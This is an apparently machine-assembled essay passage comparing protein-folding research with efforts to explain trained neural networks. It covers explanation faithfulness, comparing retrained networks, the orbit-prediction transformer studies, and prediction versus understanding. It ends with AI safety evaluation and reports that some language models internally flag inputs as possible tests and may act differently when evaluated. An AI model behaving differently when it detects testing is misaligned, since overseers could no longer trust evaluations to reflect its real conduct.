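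Researchers can, however, produce an unlimited supply of another kind of answer by changing any value inside a network, running it again and recording exactly what happens. Explainer models can learn from these results, as they can from planted traits. But predicting the results correctly shows only that an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. It doesn't show that the explanation follows the same internal steps, which they call explanatory faithfulness.

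### Could related networks replace protein families?

Much of the information AlphaFold needed came from coevolution among related proteins. Researchers can also produce related networks by training the same design again from new random weights, saving checkpoints during training, or fine-tuning copies on different data. They could use these networks as biologists use protein families, but there are several problems with doing so.

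The first difficulty is alignment. Biologists can line up related proteins residue by residue, but the seventh neuron of one network may not correspond to the seventh neuron of a retrained copy, so researchers would have to match neurons or larger features before comparing the networks. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that some individual neurons recur across networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the related problem of comparing explanations across networks.

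Checkpoints and fine-tuned copies largely avoid the alignment problem because their neurons usually keep the same positions. But they also share most of their training history, so they may have inherited many of their similarities from a common starting point. These networks resemble proteins from very closely related species, which provide little independent evidence about which residues have to match.

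The number of training runs and the number of weights are also obstacles. Morcos and his colleagues tested direct coupling analysis on protein families with at least 1,000 distinct sequences. Training a small network 1,000 times is practical, but doing so with a leading language model would be far too expensive. A protein of 100 residues has only 4,950 pairs of positions, whereas a network with a billion weights has about 5 × 10^17 pairs of weights, so the method would have to compare a much smaller set of features.

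Coevolution revealed contacts in proteins that nobody could see, but a network's connections are already known. If analysing correlated changes worked for networks, it might instead show which parts have to change together to preserve a behaviour, and so which parts serve the same function. Small networks with known mechanisms, like those in Khan and colleagues' test, would be a good place to try this.

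Brain research suggests that comparing related systems can reveal structure even when their parts don't match exactly. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains that animals doing the same task share patterns of activity across many neurons, even though their individual neurons do not correspond. Models trained on several animals can therefore make predictions about others. Researchers studied how single neurons related to the shared patterns in one such model, and could then predict which visual area of a mouse's brain a neuron came from and distinguish up to 11 cell types. However, knowing a neuron's type does not explain what its circuit computes.

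### Does training favour simple explanations?

According to *The Middle Way*, only an exponentially small fraction of possible sequences have funnelled landscapes. Evolved proteins have them, probably because selection favoured chains that fold reliably. Ordinary training does not similarly favour networks that people can describe, because the loss does not measure how easy a network is to explain.

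Training could still favour simplicity indirectly. Simon and colleagues say that researchers widely believe networks tend to learn simple functions, but have established this precisely only in special cases. Researchers also have not agreed on what kind of simplicity this is. For example, a network with small weights may be simple in a mathematical sense but still hard for a person to follow.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi see a reason to hope that people can understand trained networks, because a network that does well on new data must have picked up regularities in the world, and regularities allow shorter descriptions. But they note that a compressed file is shorter than the original without being easier to understand. They therefore only conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this is true.

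Experiments with planetary orbits show that good predictions do not guarantee a simple mechanism. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of orbits. The model predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the force of gravity, its answers implied different laws for different sets of data.

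In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure to the design of the experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated random starting code. Neighbouring positions therefore started with codes no more alike than those of distant ones, and the network never learned an accurate map. Without one, it could not calculate the distances that gravity depends on.

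Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from accumulating. The transformer then predicted orbits by fitting an ellipse to the planet's earlier path, much as Johannes Kepler had described them. When they let it use only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces. A short history is enough in Newtonian mechanics because, over a small time step Δt,

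next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity at the current position.

Design choices can therefore lead a network to a mechanism that people recognize. However, Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's law, so they could tell which restriction would help. For language models, nobody knows the equivalent law in advance.

When Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on several logical functions at once, the number of valid interpretations for each function fell as functions were added, up to about four. Making the same neurons do more jobs may be another way to narrow the choice of explanations, but the ones that remain could be more complicated. Training on several functions is also very different from evolution's pressure on proteins to fold.

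### Prediction without understanding

Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain activity also help explain it. In The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, Zador (2026) uses AlphaFold as a warning, saying that it replaces the step where understanding would have happened. By contrast, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for nerve impulses both predict the shape of an impulse and explain it, using only four variables.

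Zador mainly argues that a compact theory can be useful far from the data that inspired it. Newton's theory barely improved predictions of the planets' positions, but the same law covered falling apples and the tides. Zador grants that the public may be content with predictions if they lead to treatments. The United States spends about $200 million a year on its national arts agency and over $50 billion on its two main science agencies, and Zador doubts that a love of understanding explains the difference.

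The essay also relies on Vafa and colleagues' orbit experiment as evidence that AI models do not find such principles. Liu and colleagues had shown two months earlier that a transformer could do better with a different design. This weakens that part of the argument, but the case for compact theories does not depend on it.

In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) warn that neuroscientists may replace one black box, the brain, with another of similar complexity. One of their examples is Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Without information about the task, it can sometimes still predict well by using patterns in the sequence of choices. Serre and Pavlick think interpretability research can help turn such models into explanations. Progress in neuroscience would then depend partly on explaining trained networks, which is still an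 unsolved problem in AI research.

The Transmitter's *Trading places* proposes testing whether a prediction is also a causal explanation by checking whether it still holds after someone intervenes. The drug L-DOPA relieves symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can cause side effects such as headaches. A model might use the headaches to predict that the Parkinson's symptoms have eased, but curing the headaches would not bring those symptoms back. Explainer models could be tested in a similar way, by having them predict the results of changes unlike any in their training.

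The essay warns that fully explaining a circuit can, in the worst case, take a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Just 30 neurons can be silenced in about a billion different combinations. This resembles Levinthal's count of protein shapes, which was correct but did not describe how real proteins fold. Real networks may also be much easier to explain than the worst case. But folding theorists could point to minimal frustration as the reason real proteins avoid the worst case, and nobody has established a comparable principle for explaining networks.

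### Judging a particular model

How much these differences matter depends on what people want to know. A general theory can explain why proteins fold quickly, or help engineers choose a learning rate, without describing any particular protein or network in detail. But a drug designer needs the structure of a particular protein, and someone deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know what that model might do.

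Safety also depends on rare behaviour, which averages can hide. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one in a million conversations. A test of 100,000 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, but a billion conversations with users would produce about 1,000 cases. Removing the behaviour would barely change the average loss.

Current explanations of particular networks share some of this weakness. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether circuits account for mistakes that models make naturally. The circuits found by hand, and most of those found by automated methods, mainly preserved the models' correct behaviour and did not adequately account for their errors. A circuit can therefore score well on ordinary examples without explaining the errors that a safety investigator most needs to understand.

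Proteins also have shapes that are easy to miss, such as the second fold of a fold-switching protein, but a protein cannot recognize an experiment and change its behaviour in response. Some language models show internal signs of classifying an input as a possible test, so they may behave differently during an evaluation than in ordinary use.
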